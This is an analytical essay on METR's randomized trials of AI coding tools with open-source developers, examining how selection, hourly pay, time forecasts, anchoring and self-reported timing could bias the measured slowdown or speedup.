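TFD then made a rough estimate of how much speedup selection might be hiding. It assumed that half of all issues and half of all developers were missing. It further assumed that the speedup on missing issues was larger by the gap between 12% and 5%, and that missing developers resembled the participant with the highest estimated speedup, 25%. In round numbers, the calculation goes as follows:

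- Adding the missing issues for typical developers gives the average of 6% and 13%, or 9.5%.
- Adding them for the most favorable developers gives the average of 25% and 32%, or 28.5%.
- The average of these two results is 19%, close to the 20% that TFD reports.

TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favor a large speedup and does not present 20% as a best guess. But 20% is not an upper limit either, because the calculation takes its largest effects from issues that developers submitted, and they withheld others on which they expected AI to help even more. The 20-hour issue, with a saving of 90%, is far outside the range that TFD considered. The calculation shows that the true speedup could be several times the measured 6% without extreme effects on the missing work, provided that a lot of work is missing.

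### Noise and the lower bound

Even if selection hides part of the speedup, the true speedup could be smaller than METR's estimate, because that estimate may be too favorable by chance. For the newly recruited developers, METR estimated S at −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Suppose a very large trial with the same selection would give +3%, which is well within that interval, and selection hides five percentage points of speedup. The true S would then be −2%, a smaller speedup than the 4% that was supposed to be a lower bound.

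Noise also makes it hard to detect selection by comparing the two groups of developers. The estimated speedup was 18% for the returning developers but only 4% for the new ones, even though some of the new developers worked on smaller and newer projects, where one might expect AI to help more. Judging from the intervals, this difference is only about one standard error, so chance could explain it without supposing that the new group had lost more of its AI enthusiasts.

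METR's argument also covers only selection, and other errors could push the estimate the other way. For instance, if developers who ran several agents at once recorded too little time on AI-allowed issues, the measured S would be better than the true S, which could partly offset the selection error.

Because the repositories are open source, METR could roughly estimate how much work stayed out of the trial by comparing the issues each developer submitted with the other pull requests that developer made during the same period. This would not show how long the missing work would have taken without AI. To estimate that, METR could ask developers to list the issues they were withholding and forecast the time for each, with a promise that those issues would never be randomly assigned.

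## Does paying developers by the hour change the result?

METR paid developers $150 an hour in early 2025 and $50 an hour in late 2025. Pay influences who takes part in a trial, and it may also influence how fast they work. Developers paid by the hour earn more for an issue when they take longer over it, which seems an odd incentive in a trial that measures speed. Whether slow work biases S depends on how the extra time is divided between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed issues.

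### Hourly pay or a bonus for finishing

In early 2025, METR asked each developer to work at least 20 hours and planned to fund around 40. It paid for time spent on issues and up to two hours spent listing them. Becker and colleagues' totals imply that the 16 developers spent about 490 hours on issues, an average of 31 each, or roughly $4,600 in pay per developer. At the later rate, each developer would have earned about $1,500 on average for the same hours.

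For some developers, the limit on funded hours removes the incentive to work slowly. Someone with more than enough issues to fill 40 hours earns $6,000 at any pace, so working slowly only means finishing fewer issues. But someone with 25 hours of issues can earn another $750 by stretching them to 30. The average was well below 40 hours, so many developers could probably have gained this way.

Becker and colleagues paid developers by the hour. A bonus for each completed issue would have rewarded speed, but developers might have split their issues into smaller pieces or lowered their standards to finish sooner. The researchers expected hourly pay to have little effect beyond encouraging people to take part. They could not test this because every developer in the trial received the same rate.

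The worry about quality is the stronger of the two reasons to avoid a bonus. Developers would split their issues before assignment, which would make the issues smaller but keep the comparison between conditions fair. Lower standards, however, could bias the comparison, because a developer in a hurry can accept AI-written code without reading it properly but has no equally quick shortcut when working without AI. A bonus could therefore make AI look faster than it is at producing acceptable work.

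Peng and colleagues could pay for speed because all their programmers wrote the same small program, which counted as finished when it passed twelve automatic tests. A programmer who finished within 30 minutes earned $160, and the payment fell in steps to $20 for anyone who took more than 150 minutes. The payment was $80 at the average time with Copilot, 71 minutes, and $20 at the average time without it, 161 minutes.

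Even this scale did not reward speed equally in both groups. The payment stopped falling after 150 minutes, so programmers still working had no financial reason to hurry. Programmers without Copilot were more likely to reach that point, and all four who took over 300 minutes were in that group. This may have slightly exaggerated Copilot's benefit, although Peng and colleagues got a similar result without those four.

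### When slow work biases the result

Slack is the extra time a developer spends on an issue beyond what they would need if they were trying to finish quickly. Slack in proportion to working time leaves S unchanged, even if it is large, because it multiplies both averages by the same number. For example, if an issue needs 50 minutes with AI and 60 without, the true S is −17%. If hourly pay makes the developer take 20% longer over everything, the times become 60 and 72 minutes, and S is still −17%.

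A fixed number of minutes per issue does not cancel. If the developer adds 30 minutes to every issue, the times become 80 and 90 minutes, and S shrinks to −11%. In general, if an issue needs *b* minutes without AI and the developer adds *c* minutes in both conditions,

measured S = true S × b ÷ (b + c).

The fraction is always between zero and one, so fixed slack moves the result toward zero but never past it. Fixed slack would therefore have made METR's slowdown look smaller, and could not have created it. For example, if recorded times of 119 minutes with AI and 100 minutes without it each include ten minutes of slack, the true times are 109 and 90 minutes, and the true slowdown is 21% instead of 19%.

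Slack can reverse the sign of the measured effect only if it differs between the conditions. In the example with 50 minutes for the AI-allowed issue and 60 for the AI-disallowed one, AI saves ten minutes. If the developer adds 15 minutes of slack to the AI-allowed issue and none to the other, the recorded times are 65 and 60 minutes, and a real speedup looks like an 8% slowdown. Slack added only to AI-disallowed issues makes AI look better than it is.

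For slack measured as a percentage of the time needed, the relation is

1 + measured S = (1 + true S) × (1 + slack with AI allowed) ÷ (1 + slack with AI disallowed).

If AI had no effect, developers would have to take 19% more slack on AI-allowed issues to produce METR's early-2025 estimate. If AI cut their time by 20%, as they believed afterwards, they would have to take 49% more. For example, an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI would need only 80 minutes with it, but the developer would have to spend 119. However, about two percentage points of unequal slack would bring the lower end of the confidence interval to zero.

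### Does using AI encourage slack?

Hourly pay makes it less expensive for a developer to experiment with AI. One developer in the early-2025 trial wasted at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then reverted all the changes and did the work by hand. With a speed bonus, this developer might have given up on AI sooner. Instead, the developer was paid $150 an hour for the failed attempt. Failed attempts of this kind happen only on AI-allowed issues, so the time they add doesn't cancel out when those issues are compared with the ones where AI wasn't allowed.

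Several developers said that taking part in the trial sometimes led them to overuse AI. Becker and colleagues asked all the developers whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it or used it as much as possible. The estimated slowdown was larger for those who had experimented with AI or used it as much as possible, but Becker and colleagues did not consider the difference clear. The answers also don't separate the effect of pay from that of curiosity about a new tool or a wish to give METR something to study.

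AI can also make it easier to get distracted. In the labeled screen recordings, developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of their time on AI-allowed issues. One said that he "spends time on Twitter" while waiting for AI output, though another never waited more than about 20 seconds. On an issue that took 119 minutes, the 4% of time spent waiting for AI is about five minutes, and removing all of it would reduce a 19% slowdown to about 14%. Most of this waiting was probably a necessary part of using the tools, so someone working for a bonus would have had to wait too.

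Maintainers would probably slack off somewhat even if METR weren't paying them. If AI makes work more comfortable and they slow down as a result, they may do the same outside the trial. That slowdown is part of AI's real effect on how long their work takes, even though they could work faster. Hourly pay biases the result only to the extent that it changes the difference in slack between working with AI and working without it.

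The developers also had reasons not to waste time. They had chosen the issues themselves and wanted the work done, they were recording their screens, and an extra hour on one bug left them an hour less for the next. Any dawdling could also have happened in either condition. A developer who resented writing repetitive tests by hand, for example, might have worked slowly on AI-disallowed issues, which would have hidden some of the slowdown.

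### Evidence from windshields and trees

Economists have measured how much faster people work when their pay depends on output. Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996) studied Safelite Glass, an American company that switched its windshield installers from hourly wages to pay per installation in 1994 and 1995. Installers earned about $20 per installation, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. Output per worker rose by about 36%. When Lazear compared each installer's output before and after the switch, the rise was 20%.

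These figures are differences on the log scale, equivalent to ratios of about 1.43 and 1.22. Lazear (2000), a later article with the same title, reports a total rise of 44%. The total rise differed from the rise for a given worker largely because the mix of workers at Safelite changed. After the switch, the company became better at keeping its most productive installers. The form of pay thus affected both who worked there and how fast they worked.

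Safelite's management had changed shortly before the switch in pay, which makes a before-and-after comparison less certain. Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, avoided this problem with an experiment much like METR's. Nine tree planters in British Columbia each worked some days for a fixed wage and others for a payment per tree, in random order. They did not know they were in an experiment. They planted an average of 1,037 trees a day on the fixed wage and 1,256 when paid per tree, and Shearer puts the gain at about 20%.

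Twenty percent more output in the same working day means the planters took 20% longer per tree on a fixed wage. Similar slack among METR's developers would cancel out if it affected all their issues, but it would account for the entire slowdown if it affected only the AI-allowed ones.

Slack can also vary with the work. The gain from paying per tree was about 8% on one plot of land and 31% on another. If AI-allowed issues had as much slack as the second plot and AI-disallowed issues as much as the first, the ratio would be 1.31 ÷ 1.08, or 1.21, and S would be +21% even if AI made no difference. This example is extreme, but it shows that the size of a measured effect doesn't by itself rule out slack as the cause.

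Maintainers probably slack less than tree planters, because planting is exhausting and earns the planter only money, while maintainers also benefit from fixing bugs in their own projects. However, Lazear notes that employers who pay by the hour usually set a minimum level of output and dismiss workers who keep falling below it. METR paid for the hours worked whatever the pace, so its developers could slow down with less risk. A difference in slack of a few percentage points seems plausible, but 19 points seems unlikely for people who had chosen the work themselves.

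The same two studies support METR's caution about bonuses. Safelite could usually spot bad work quickly because the windshield broke. The installer then had to replace it without pay and pay for the glass. The tree-planting firm checked its planters' work, and Shearer found no difference in quality between the two forms of pay. A flaw in a large software project may not appear for months, by which time METR would have paid the bonus.

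### The pay cut in late 2025

By late 2025, METR's trial paid new participants a third as much as before to work without AI on half of their tasks. The lower rate mattered most to developers who expected AI to save them a lot of time. One such participant held back issues from the trial that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

Suppose, as an illustration, that this developer values an hour of free time at $100 and would do the issue with AI anyway. At $50 an hour, submitting it to the trial has two possible outcomes:

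- With AI allowed, the developer works the same two hours and gains $100.
- With AI disallowed, METR pays $1,000 for 20 hours, but the developer gives up 18 extra hours worth $1,800, and so loses $800.

The average is a loss of $350, so the developer has reason to keep the issue out. At $150 an hour, the developer gains $300 in the first case and $1,200 in the second, so submitting it is worthwhile. An issue that takes five hours with AI and ten without is worth submitting at either rate. In this example, the pay cut removes only the issue on which the developer expects AI to help most. The same reasoning applies to the decision to join the trial.

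METR judged from interviews and surveys that the lower rate probably made developers more selective, but that their higher expectations of AI mattered more. The participants it quotes don't mention money, which supports this view. But the two causes are hard to separate, because high expectations give a developer a financial reason to stay out only when the pay is lower than what the developer thinks an hour is worth. In the illustration, the developer has no such reason at $150 an hour, however much time AI would save.

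The pay cut may also have changed how fast people worked. A developer who wasted ten minutes earned $25 for them at the old rate and about $8 at the new one. Suppose wasted time added 6% to AI-allowed issues at the higher rate and 2% at the lower rate, but added nothing to AI-disallowed issues. S would then fall from +19% to about +15% between the trials even if the tools had not improved. This would exaggerate AI's progress, but the effect is probably small compared with the change from +19% for the original group to −18% for its returning members.

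METR's separate estimates for returning and new developers don't isolate the effect of pay, because both groups received $50 an hour. Comparing the returning developers with their own earlier results keeps the people the same, but the tools and issues changed along with the pay rate. The ten who returned may also differ from the six who didn't in how much they needed the money or minded working without AI.

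METR could measure the effect of pay by randomly offering developers either $50 or $150 an hour, then comparing how many joined, which issues they submitted and how large S was in each group. It is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly at higher rates, which might bring back some of the missing developers. Higher hourly pay would also increase the reward for working slowly. METR's November 2026 pilot avoided that problem by giving everyone eight hours of active time on the same task and comparing how far they got.

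## What are the developers' time forecasts for, and can they distort the result?

Developers in METR's trials forecast how long each issue would take before they learned its condition. METR uses these forecasts to adjust for large differences in the size of issues, which makes its estimate of S more precise. This works even when the forecasts are poor. But a forecast could distort the result if it influences the developer. Someone who has predicted 90 minutes may work toward that figure, or later remember having worked for about that long.

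### Two forecasts before the coin flip

Developers forecast how long each issue would take with AI and without it. METR's main analysis uses only the forecast without AI, as a measure of the issue's size. The difference between the two forecasts shows how much the developer expected AI to help.

METR had to collect the forecasts before assignment, because a later forecast could depend on whether AI was allowed. Suppose METR had asked for a single forecast after the coin flip. A developer who expects AI to save 24% would forecast 76 minutes for an AI-allowed issue and 100 minutes for an AI-disallowed issue of the same size. If the issues then took 119 and 100 minutes, the AI-allowed one would look like a small issue that badly overran. An analysis that divided each time by its forecast would estimate S as 119 ÷ 76 − 1, or +57%, although the true value is +19%.

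### The regression

Becker and colleagues estimate S with a regression, a method that finds the version of a formula that best fits the data. Their formula is

log T = a + b × AI + d × log F + error,

where T is the time an issue took, F is the developer's forecast without AI, and the logarithms are natural ones. The other terms work as follows:

- AI is 1 for an AI-allowed issue and 0 for an AI-disallowed one.
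- b is the change in log T from allowing AI, for issues with the same forecast.
- d describes how actual times grow with forecasts. If d is 1, an issue with twice the forecast typically takes twice as long. If d is 0.8, it takes about 1.7 times as long.
- a sets the general level. If developers typically needed twice their forecast on issues of every size, d would be 1 and a would be log 2, or about 0.69.
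- The error covers everything else, such as a bug that turns out to have a second cause.

Adding on the log scale means multiplying on the ordinary one, so allowing AI multiplies the typical time by exp(b). The percentage change is therefore

S = exp(b) − 1.

In Recht's paraphrase of the model, each time is the forecast multiplied by a constant for the condition and by a random "fudge factor". This is the special case in which d is 1. METR estimates d from the data, so its model also allows for developers who underestimate small issues and overestimate large ones.

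Anyone can recover b and its standard error from the published result. A slowdown of 19% means that b is log 1.19, or 0.174. The 95% interval that METR gives, from +2% to +39%, runs from 0.020 to 0.329 on the log scale. It extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of b, so the standard error is

(0.329 − 0.020) ÷ (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.08.

The interval is symmetric around b but slightly lopsided once converted to a percentage, extending 17 percentage points below the estimate and 20 above it. If METR calculated its late-2025 intervals the same way, the standard errors were about 0.14 for the ten returning developers and 0.06 for the new ones.

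### How accurate were the forecasts?

Becker and colleagues compared forecasts with actual times using the correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlation was 0.64 between the forecast with AI and the actual time for AI-allowed issues, and 0.59 between the forecast without AI and the actual time for AI-disallowed issues. Squaring these numbers shows that the forecasts account for 41% and 35% of the variation in times. Developers could usually tell a big issue from a small one, but they often misjudged individual issues badly.

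The jsdom maintainer's list has misses in both directions:

| Issue | Condition | Forecast (minutes) | Actual (minutes) | Difference (minutes) | Difference in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of a slow test | AI-allowed | 30 | 247 | +217 | +2.11 |
| Writing many tests | AI-allowed | 60 | 260 | +200 | +1.47 |
| Infrastructure work | AI-disallowed | 60 | 90 | +30 | +0.41 |
| Bug fix | AI-disallowed | 20 | 6 | −14 | −1.20 |

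In the table, the overrun on the slow test is about 15 times as large as the time saved on the bug fix when measured in minutes, but less than twice as large on the log scale. Because the regression uses logarithms, a large overrun affects it much less than it would affect a comparison of average times.

On average, developers forecast their work without AI fairly well, and most of their error came from misjudging AI. Issues took two hours on average, and the mean time was 34% higher with AI allowed, which implies means of about 135 minutes for AI-allowed issues and 101 minutes for AI-disallowed ones. Developers had forecast an average of 106 minutes for the AI-disallowed issues, about 5% too high. For the AI-allowed issues, they had forecast an average of 87 minutes with AI, and the work took about 55% longer than that.

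### Why poor forecasts don't bias the estimate

If every developer had forecast half the time an issue really needed, each log F would be too low by the same 0.69, so a would rise to compensate and b would stay the same. A developer who pads every forecast to look reliable does not distort b either.

Erratic mistakes don't push b in a particular direction, because the issues are assigned at random. An issue that will take eight times its forecast is as likely to be AI-allowed as AI-disallowed. If developers wrote down random numbers, d would be close to zero and the regression would just compare the average log time in the two groups, which is still fair but noisier than a comparison that uses informative forecasts.

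The forecasts help by reducing this noise. If they account for a share r² of the variation in log times, using them multiplies the standard error by about √(1 − r²). METR's correlations are for times in minutes, but similar values on the log scale would reduce the standard error by about a fifth. To get the same precision without forecasts, METR would have needed roughly 130 to 170 more issues than the 246 it had.

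Without the forecasts, the standard error would have been about 0.10, and the same headline estimate of +19% would have had an interval from about −2% to +45%, which is compatible with no effect.

A lot of noise remains even with the forecasts. A standard error of 0.08 with groups of 136 and 110 issues implies that the regression errors have a standard deviation of about 0.62, so a miss by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction is typical. Better forecasts would make future trials noticeably more precise. METR could, for example, ask developers to look up how long similar issues took them in the past.

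### From +34% to +19%

The ratio of the two mean times gives a slowdown of 34% rather than 19%, partly because developers had forecast longer times for the AI-allowed issues, 116 minutes on average against 106. Dividing by this imbalance gives

1.34 ÷ (116 ÷ 106) ≈ 1.22,

or a slowdown of about 22%. The imbalance explains most of the gap, but not all of it. The calculation also assumes that actual times grow in proportion to forecasts. If they grow more slowly, with d equal to 0.8, it removes less and leaves about +25%.

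The rest of the gap can arise because the regression compares average logarithms of the times, while the simple ratio compares average times, so the two can disagree even when the groups are perfectly balanced. Suppose two issues would each take 60 minutes without AI, but with AI one takes 30 minutes and the other 120. The mean time rises from 60 to 75 minutes, so S is +25%. On the log scale, the halving and the doubling cancel, so the estimated effect is zero.

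Both answers are valid. Comparing mean times shows how many hours AI will add to a month's work, since the hour lost on one issue outweighs the half hour saved on the other. The typical proportional change on an issue comes from averaging the logarithms. METR defines S as a ratio of mean times, but estimates it from logarithms because the result is less sensitive to a few extremely long issues.

Taking logarithms probably accounts for more of the gap than one would infer from the division above. Becker and colleagues report that the median forecast of the time needed without AI was almost the same in both conditions, so the higher average for AI-allowed issues came mostly from the longer issues in that group. Logarithms reduce the influence of those issues before the regression adjusts for forecasts.

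Becker and colleagues calculated the developers' forecast speedup of 24% as a ratio of mean times, dividing the average forecast with AI by the average forecast without it. The closest match among the measured results is therefore the slowdown of about 22%, not the 19% usually given beside the forecast. The difference between the two slowdowns is small compared with the noise, and the developers were wrong by more than 40 percentage points in either case.

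### When exp(b) misstates the change in mean time

Becker and colleagues convert b into a change in mean time by assuming that the errors are independent of the condition. This assumption fails if AI makes completion times more variable. It could plausibly do so, since the tool might write the whole change from a single prompt on one issue, while on another the developer might waste an hour on it before starting again by hand.

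Greater variability raises the mean because times are lopsided. An issue forecast at one hour can take five hours longer than that, but it can't take five hours less. If the errors follow a normal distribution on the log scale, with standard deviation s₁ for AI-allowed issues and s₀ for AI-disallowed ones, then

1 + S = exp(b) × exp((s₁² − s₀²) ÷ 2).

The second factor is 1 when the spreads are equal. With illustrative spreads of 0.7 and 0.8, an estimate of +19% corresponds to the following changes in mean time:

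| Spread with AI allowed | Spread with AI disallowed | Change in mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | +19% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | +28% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | +10% |

So a difference in spread that would be hard to see in a graph can move the result by nine percentage points. If the effect is small, the same difference can change its sign. An estimate of −4%, like METR's for the new developers in late 2025, would mean a 3% increase in mean time if the spreads were 0.8 and 0.7. AI would then slightly shorten the time spent on a typical issue but increase the total hours.

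The error was probably smaller in the early-2025 trial than in the table. The overall spread in that trial was about 0.62, and spreads of 0.66 with AI and 0.58 without it would turn +19% into +25%. The rough calculation from mean times gave +22% to +25%, which is consistent with a modest difference in spread but could also be due to chance. If AI did make times more variable, METR's figure understates the slowdown in total hours.

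The model also assumes that every error has the same variance. If that is wrong, the conversion into mean time becomes less accurate, but b itself is much less affected. Random assignment makes b a fair estimate of the average change in log time whether or not the variances are equal, and Becker and colleagues calculate its interval with HC3 standard errors, which allow the variances to differ. The simple summary that Recht prefers would help here, because the standard deviation in each condition would let readers see whether AI made times more variable.

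Variability could also explain some of the developers' optimism. METR asked how long an issue "would" take, without saying whether it wanted the most likely time or the average. Suppose a kind of issue always takes 80 minutes without AI. With AI, it takes 60 minutes in three cases out of four and 240 minutes in the other. A developer who gives the most likely time will correctly forecast a saving of 25%, even though AI raises the average time by 31%, to 105 minutes.

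If this were the main explanation, most AI-allowed issues would have been quick, and a few very long ones would have caused the slowdown. But when Becker and colleagues ranked the times in each condition and compared them rank by rank, the AI-allowed time was longer at nearly every rank, including among the quicker issues.

### Other ways to calculate the slowdown

Researchers can often get a different answer by choosing a different formula, so Becker and colleagues tried four alternatives to their main regression:

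- the plain ratio of mean times;
- a regression of log time on the condition alone, without forecasts;
- a regression that uses the forecast with AI in place of the forecast without it;
- the main regression with a separate baseline for each developer.

All four showed a slowdown, and Becker and colleagues describe the results as similar. The regression without forecasts is the most informative check, because if the adjustment for forecasts had created the slowdown, leaving them out should have made it disappear. The adjustment makes the estimated slowdown smaller than the one given by the plain ratio of mean times.

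The forecast with AI can serve as the measure of size even though it contains the developer's mistaken expectations about AI. Developers also made that forecast before assignment, so their expectations were equally mistaken in both groups, on average.

Becker and colleagues also examined the errors from their main regression and concluded that its assumptions were reasonable. These checks make it unlikely that the slowdown comes from the choice of formula. They can't reveal a fault in the recorded times, because all five formulas use the same times. If developers recorded too many minutes on AI-allowed issues, for example, every formula would show too large a slowdown.

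### Working toward a forecast

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their judgments toward a number they already have in mind. Much of the research on anchoring in software work concerns how people make forecasts. Jørgensen and Grimstad, in *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*, give the example of a client who expects an unrealistically low cost, which can lower the developers' forecast. Aranda (2011), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, summarizes laboratory research which found that such information can strongly affect estimates.

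Influences of this kind may make the forecasts in METR's trials worse, but they don't bias the measured effect of AI, because they act before assignment and so affect both conditions alike. For instance, the instructions asked for the estimate without AI first, and developers may have produced the estimate with AI by subtracting something from it. That could distort the 24% speedup they forecast, but not the measured 19% slowdown.

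The greater danger is that the forecast changes how the developer works. A developer who predicted two hours and finishes in 80 minutes may spend the remaining time polishing the code. One who reaches two hours without finishing may hurry or settle for a simpler solution. The forecast could also distort the recorded time without changing the work, if a developer who isn't sure how long an issue took writes down something close to the prediction.

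Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010), in *Finishing on time*, tested whether predictions change behavior. In four experiments, they used anchors to lead people to predict that they would finish a task relatively early or late, and then recorded when the participants started or finished it. The predictions influenced when people finished tasks that they did in one continuous session, but not when they finished tasks that took several sessions.

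Most issues in the early-2025 trial were small enough for one session, so they resemble the tasks on which predictions had an effect. But someone who predicts an early finish may finish earlier by starting sooner rather than working faster, which would not change the active time that METR measures. The experiments therefore make anchoring plausible in METR's trials but don't show how large it would be.

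### Which condition would anchoring favor?

How anchoring affects S depends on which forecast the developer has in mind. Suppose an issue really takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, and anchoring moves the recorded time a quarter of the way toward the forecast.

If the developer remembers only the forecast without AI, and that forecast was correct at 100 minutes, the AI-disallowed time stays at 100 and the AI-allowed time falls from 119 to about 114. Anchoring therefore shrinks the measured slowdown from 19% to 14%. It would shrink a speedup in the same way.

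A developer is perhaps more likely to remember the forecast that matches the condition. If the developer expected AI to save 24%, the forecast with AI allowed would be 76 minutes. Anchoring to it would lower the AI-allowed time from 119 to about 108 minutes, and the measured slowdown would be only 8%. This would bias the result in AI's favor, because the developer aims for a shorter time when AI is available.

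Both cases follow from one formula. If k is the fraction of the way that the recorded time moves toward the forecast, and the forecast without AI is correct, then

measured S = (1 − k) × true S + k × anchor S,

where the anchor S is the percentage change between the forecasts that the developer has in mind for the two conditions. It is zero when the developer uses the same forecast for both, and −24% when the developer uses the matching forecast for each.

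With k at a quarter and matching forecasts, a measured slowdown of 19% would correspond to a true slowdown of about 33%. Anchoring is a poor explanation for METR's early-2025 result because the developers expected AI to help, so working toward their expectations would have hidden some of the slowdown.

Anchoring could have exaggerated the slowdown only if it affected the two conditions very differently. For example, developers might have hurried to meet their forecasts when working without AI but ignored them when using it. This would have shortened the AI-disallowed times if the forecasts for those issues were too short. But on average those forecasts were slightly longer than the recorded times, so anchoring would more likely have raised the average, though it could still have shortened the times on some issues.

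METR's data set some limits on how strong anchoring was. AI-allowed issues took far longer on average than developers had forecast, and a typical error in the regression was a factor of about 1.9, so developers clearly weren't working to a strict schedule. Weaker anchoring is harder to rule out, because forecasts and times would be correlated even if the forecasts had no influence on the work. A maintainer who knows the code will forecast more time for an issue that needs more.

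METR could measure anchoring by asking developers to forecast times for a randomly chosen half of their issues and having a colleague privately forecast the rest. If the developers' forecasts influence their work, S should differ between the halves. The colleague's forecasts would probably be less accurate, which would make the estimate of S somewhat less precise but would not bias it.

Such a test would be more valuable now than in early 2025, because anchoring casts more doubt on a measured speedup than on a measured slowdown. When developers expect AI to save time, working toward their forecasts can produce a measured speedup even if AI has no effect. Suppose AI has no effect, but developers expect it to save 40% and their recorded times move a tenth of the way toward the matching forecasts. S would be −4%, the same as METR's estimate for the new developers in late 2025. METR argues that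 selection made its late-2025 estimate understate the speedup from AI, but anchoring would have had the opposite effect, and developers' expectations had risen since the first trial.

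## What counts as time spent on an issue, and can developers time themselves?

Developers timed themselves in both of METR's field trials. Errors in their reports are unlikely to explain the early-2025 slowdown, because screen recordings gave almost the same result. Timing has become harder since then because agents now work unattended, and even developers who measure their time accurately may not know which minutes to count toward which issue.

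### What developers had to report

Becker and colleagues had developers report their active time on each issue separately for the periods before and after review. Time before review covered understanding the issue, writing and testing the code, and preparing the pull request. Time after review covered changes the reviewer asked for and merge conflicts, which arise when someone else changes the same code. Work after review averaged 15 minutes on AI-allowed issues and 9 minutes on AI-disallowed ones, about a tenth of the total, so errors in the time reported before review matter much more.

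Leaving out waits for reviewers makes sense. A three-day wait is 4,320 minutes, 36 times the average time spent on an issue in the trial. If developers had included such waits, differences between reviewers' schedules would have obscured any effect of AI.

METR's rule also leaves out the time the reviewer spends finding problems, though it counts the time the author spends on revisions. Chen and Stratton found that when firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. If AI saves the author 20 minutes but adds 15 minutes to the reviewer's work, the trial records 20 minutes saved, although the project saved only five.

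Becker and colleagues did not specify in their written instructions whether waiting for AI output counts as active time. The answer matters because these waits account for about five percentage points of the measured slowdown.

### Errors that add noise and errors that add bias

Some developers round to the nearest quarter hour or forget to stop a timer at lunch. If such errors are unrelated to the condition, they only widen the confidence interval, and not by much. The regression errors in the early-2025 trial had a standard deviation of about 0.62 on the log scale. Suppose that reported times are typically off by about 20%, or 0.2 on that scale. With perfect timing, the standard deviation would have been

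√(0.62² − 0.2²) ≈ 0.59,

and the interval would have been only about 5% narrower. Most of the noise comes from the issues themselves, which vary far more than the developers' timing errors.

Like slack, errors that change the times in both conditions by the same percentage cancel out. Forgetting a fixed number of minutes on each issue exaggerates the effect. For example, if developers report 119 minutes with AI and 100 without it, the reported slowdown is 19%. If they forgot ten minutes on every issue, the true times are 129 and 110 minutes, and the true slowdown is 17%.

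Bias can be larger when the error depends on the condition. Such an error works like unequal slack. If developers over-report AI-allowed time by 10% relative to AI-disallowed time, 1 + S rises by 10%.

The following table shows what METR's early-2025 result would become after correcting for different errors of this kind.

| Over-reporting of AI-allowed time, relative to AI-disallowed time | Corrected S | Corrected 95% interval |
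|---|---|---|
| −5% (under-reporting) | +25% | +7% to +46% |
| 0% | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 2% | +17% | 0% to +36% |
| 5% | +13% | −3% to +32% |
| 10% | +8% | −7% to +26% |
| 19% | 0% | −14% to +17% |

If AI had no effect, developers would have had to over-report AI-allowed time by 19% relative to AI-disallowed time to produce the whole slowdown. AI-allowed issues averaged about 135 reported minutes, so about 22 of those minutes would have to be over-reported. But an error of 2%, or less than three minutes per issue, would bring the lower end of the interval to zero.

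### Which way would developers err?

After the trial, the developers still thought AI had made them faster. If they had reported their times from a general impression, the reports would have shown a speedup rather than a 19% slowdown, so they must have relied on something better. If impressions still had some influence, they would have led the developers to report too little time on AI-allowed issues, and the true slowdown was probably larger than 19%.

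Developers had a financial incentive to overreport their time, because METR paid them for the hours they reported. But the hourly rate was the same in both conditions, and padding the hours would have been risky because they could be compared with screen recordings.

Breaks could make AI look slower than it is. Suppose an issue takes 100 minutes of work without AI, and the developer stops the timer for a ten-minute break. With AI, the developer works for 90 minutes and takes the ten-minute break while the AI generates code, leaving the timer running. The developer reports 100 minutes in both cases, so S is zero. But the issue and the break together took 110 minutes without AI and only 100 with it.

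### The check against screen recordings

Becker and colleagues also calculated the slowdown from the total length of each issue's screen recordings and got 25%, compared with 24% from self-reports on the same issues. Relative to the recordings, developers under-reported their time on AI-allowed issues by about 1%, which makes AI look slightly better in the self-reports.

The check covered only some of the 246 issues, since self-reports for all of them gave +19%. Becker and colleagues do not state how many it covered or how they chose them. For a separate analysis of how developers spent their time, they started with 128 recordings labeled by activity. They excluded issues where the developer had cheated, more than a tenth of the recording was broken, or the reported and recorded times differed by more than 20%, which left 74 recordings.

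If the check used those 74, some of the agreement was built in, because the exclusions had already removed the worst mismatches. The check would still be informative, because developers could have over-reported every AI-allowed issue by 15% and under-reported every AI-disallowed issue by 15% without exceeding the 20% limit, and the two methods would then have disagreed widely. The published counts also imply that the exclusions removed similar shares of both groups, 30 of 74 AI-allowed recordings and 24 of 54 AI-disallowed ones. Mismatches therefore don't seem to have been concentrated in one condition, although these counts combine all three reasons for exclusion.

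A check of this size could still miss a small bias. Suppose that it covered those 44 AI-allowed and 30 AI-disallowed issues, and that reported and recorded times typically differed by 10%. The standard error of the difference between conditions would be

0.1 × √(1/44 + 1/30) ≈ 0.024,

so the check could miss a relative error of up to about 5%. It would easily detect the 19% error needed to explain the whole slowdown, but not the 2% error that would bring the interval to zero.

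The two measures may not be independent, either. Becker and colleagues did not tell developers how to keep time, so developers could easily have copied the length of a recording. At least one seems to have done so. The jsdom maintainer took the total of 31.25 hours from the recordings, and a time such as 4 hours and 7 minutes looks more like it was copied than remembered. METR also went through each developer's data in the exit interviews and confirmed any corrections, which could have brought the two measures closer together.

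If most developers copied their times from the recordings, the check mainly shows that they copied correctly. That would make the check less informative but the times more reliable, because a recording's length doesn't depend on anyone's memory or opinion of AI. The remaining errors would come from work done while the recorder was off, such as thinking about a bug on a walk. Many developers also didn't record small edits after review. Since AI-allowed issues had slightly more work after review, missing these edits would make the slowdown look smaller.

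A recording keeps running while the developer waits for AI or looks at something else. The reported times closely matched the recordings on average, so developers apparently counted most waits for AI as active time. This was reasonable in early 2025, when waits were short.

### When the agent works alone

Suppose an issue takes 50 minutes without AI. With AI, the developer writes a prompt for 10 minutes, an agent works for 40 minutes, and the developer reviews the result for 15 minutes. This invented issue gives two very different results:

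- The elapsed time is 10 + 40 + 15 = 65 minutes, so S is +30%.
- The active time is 10 + 15 = 25 minutes, so S is −50%.

Elapsed time and active time are both valid measures, but of different things. Elapsed time shows how soon users get the fix or someone can start work that depends on it. Active time shows how much of the developer's attention the issue needs, which limits how many issues one person can finish in a week.

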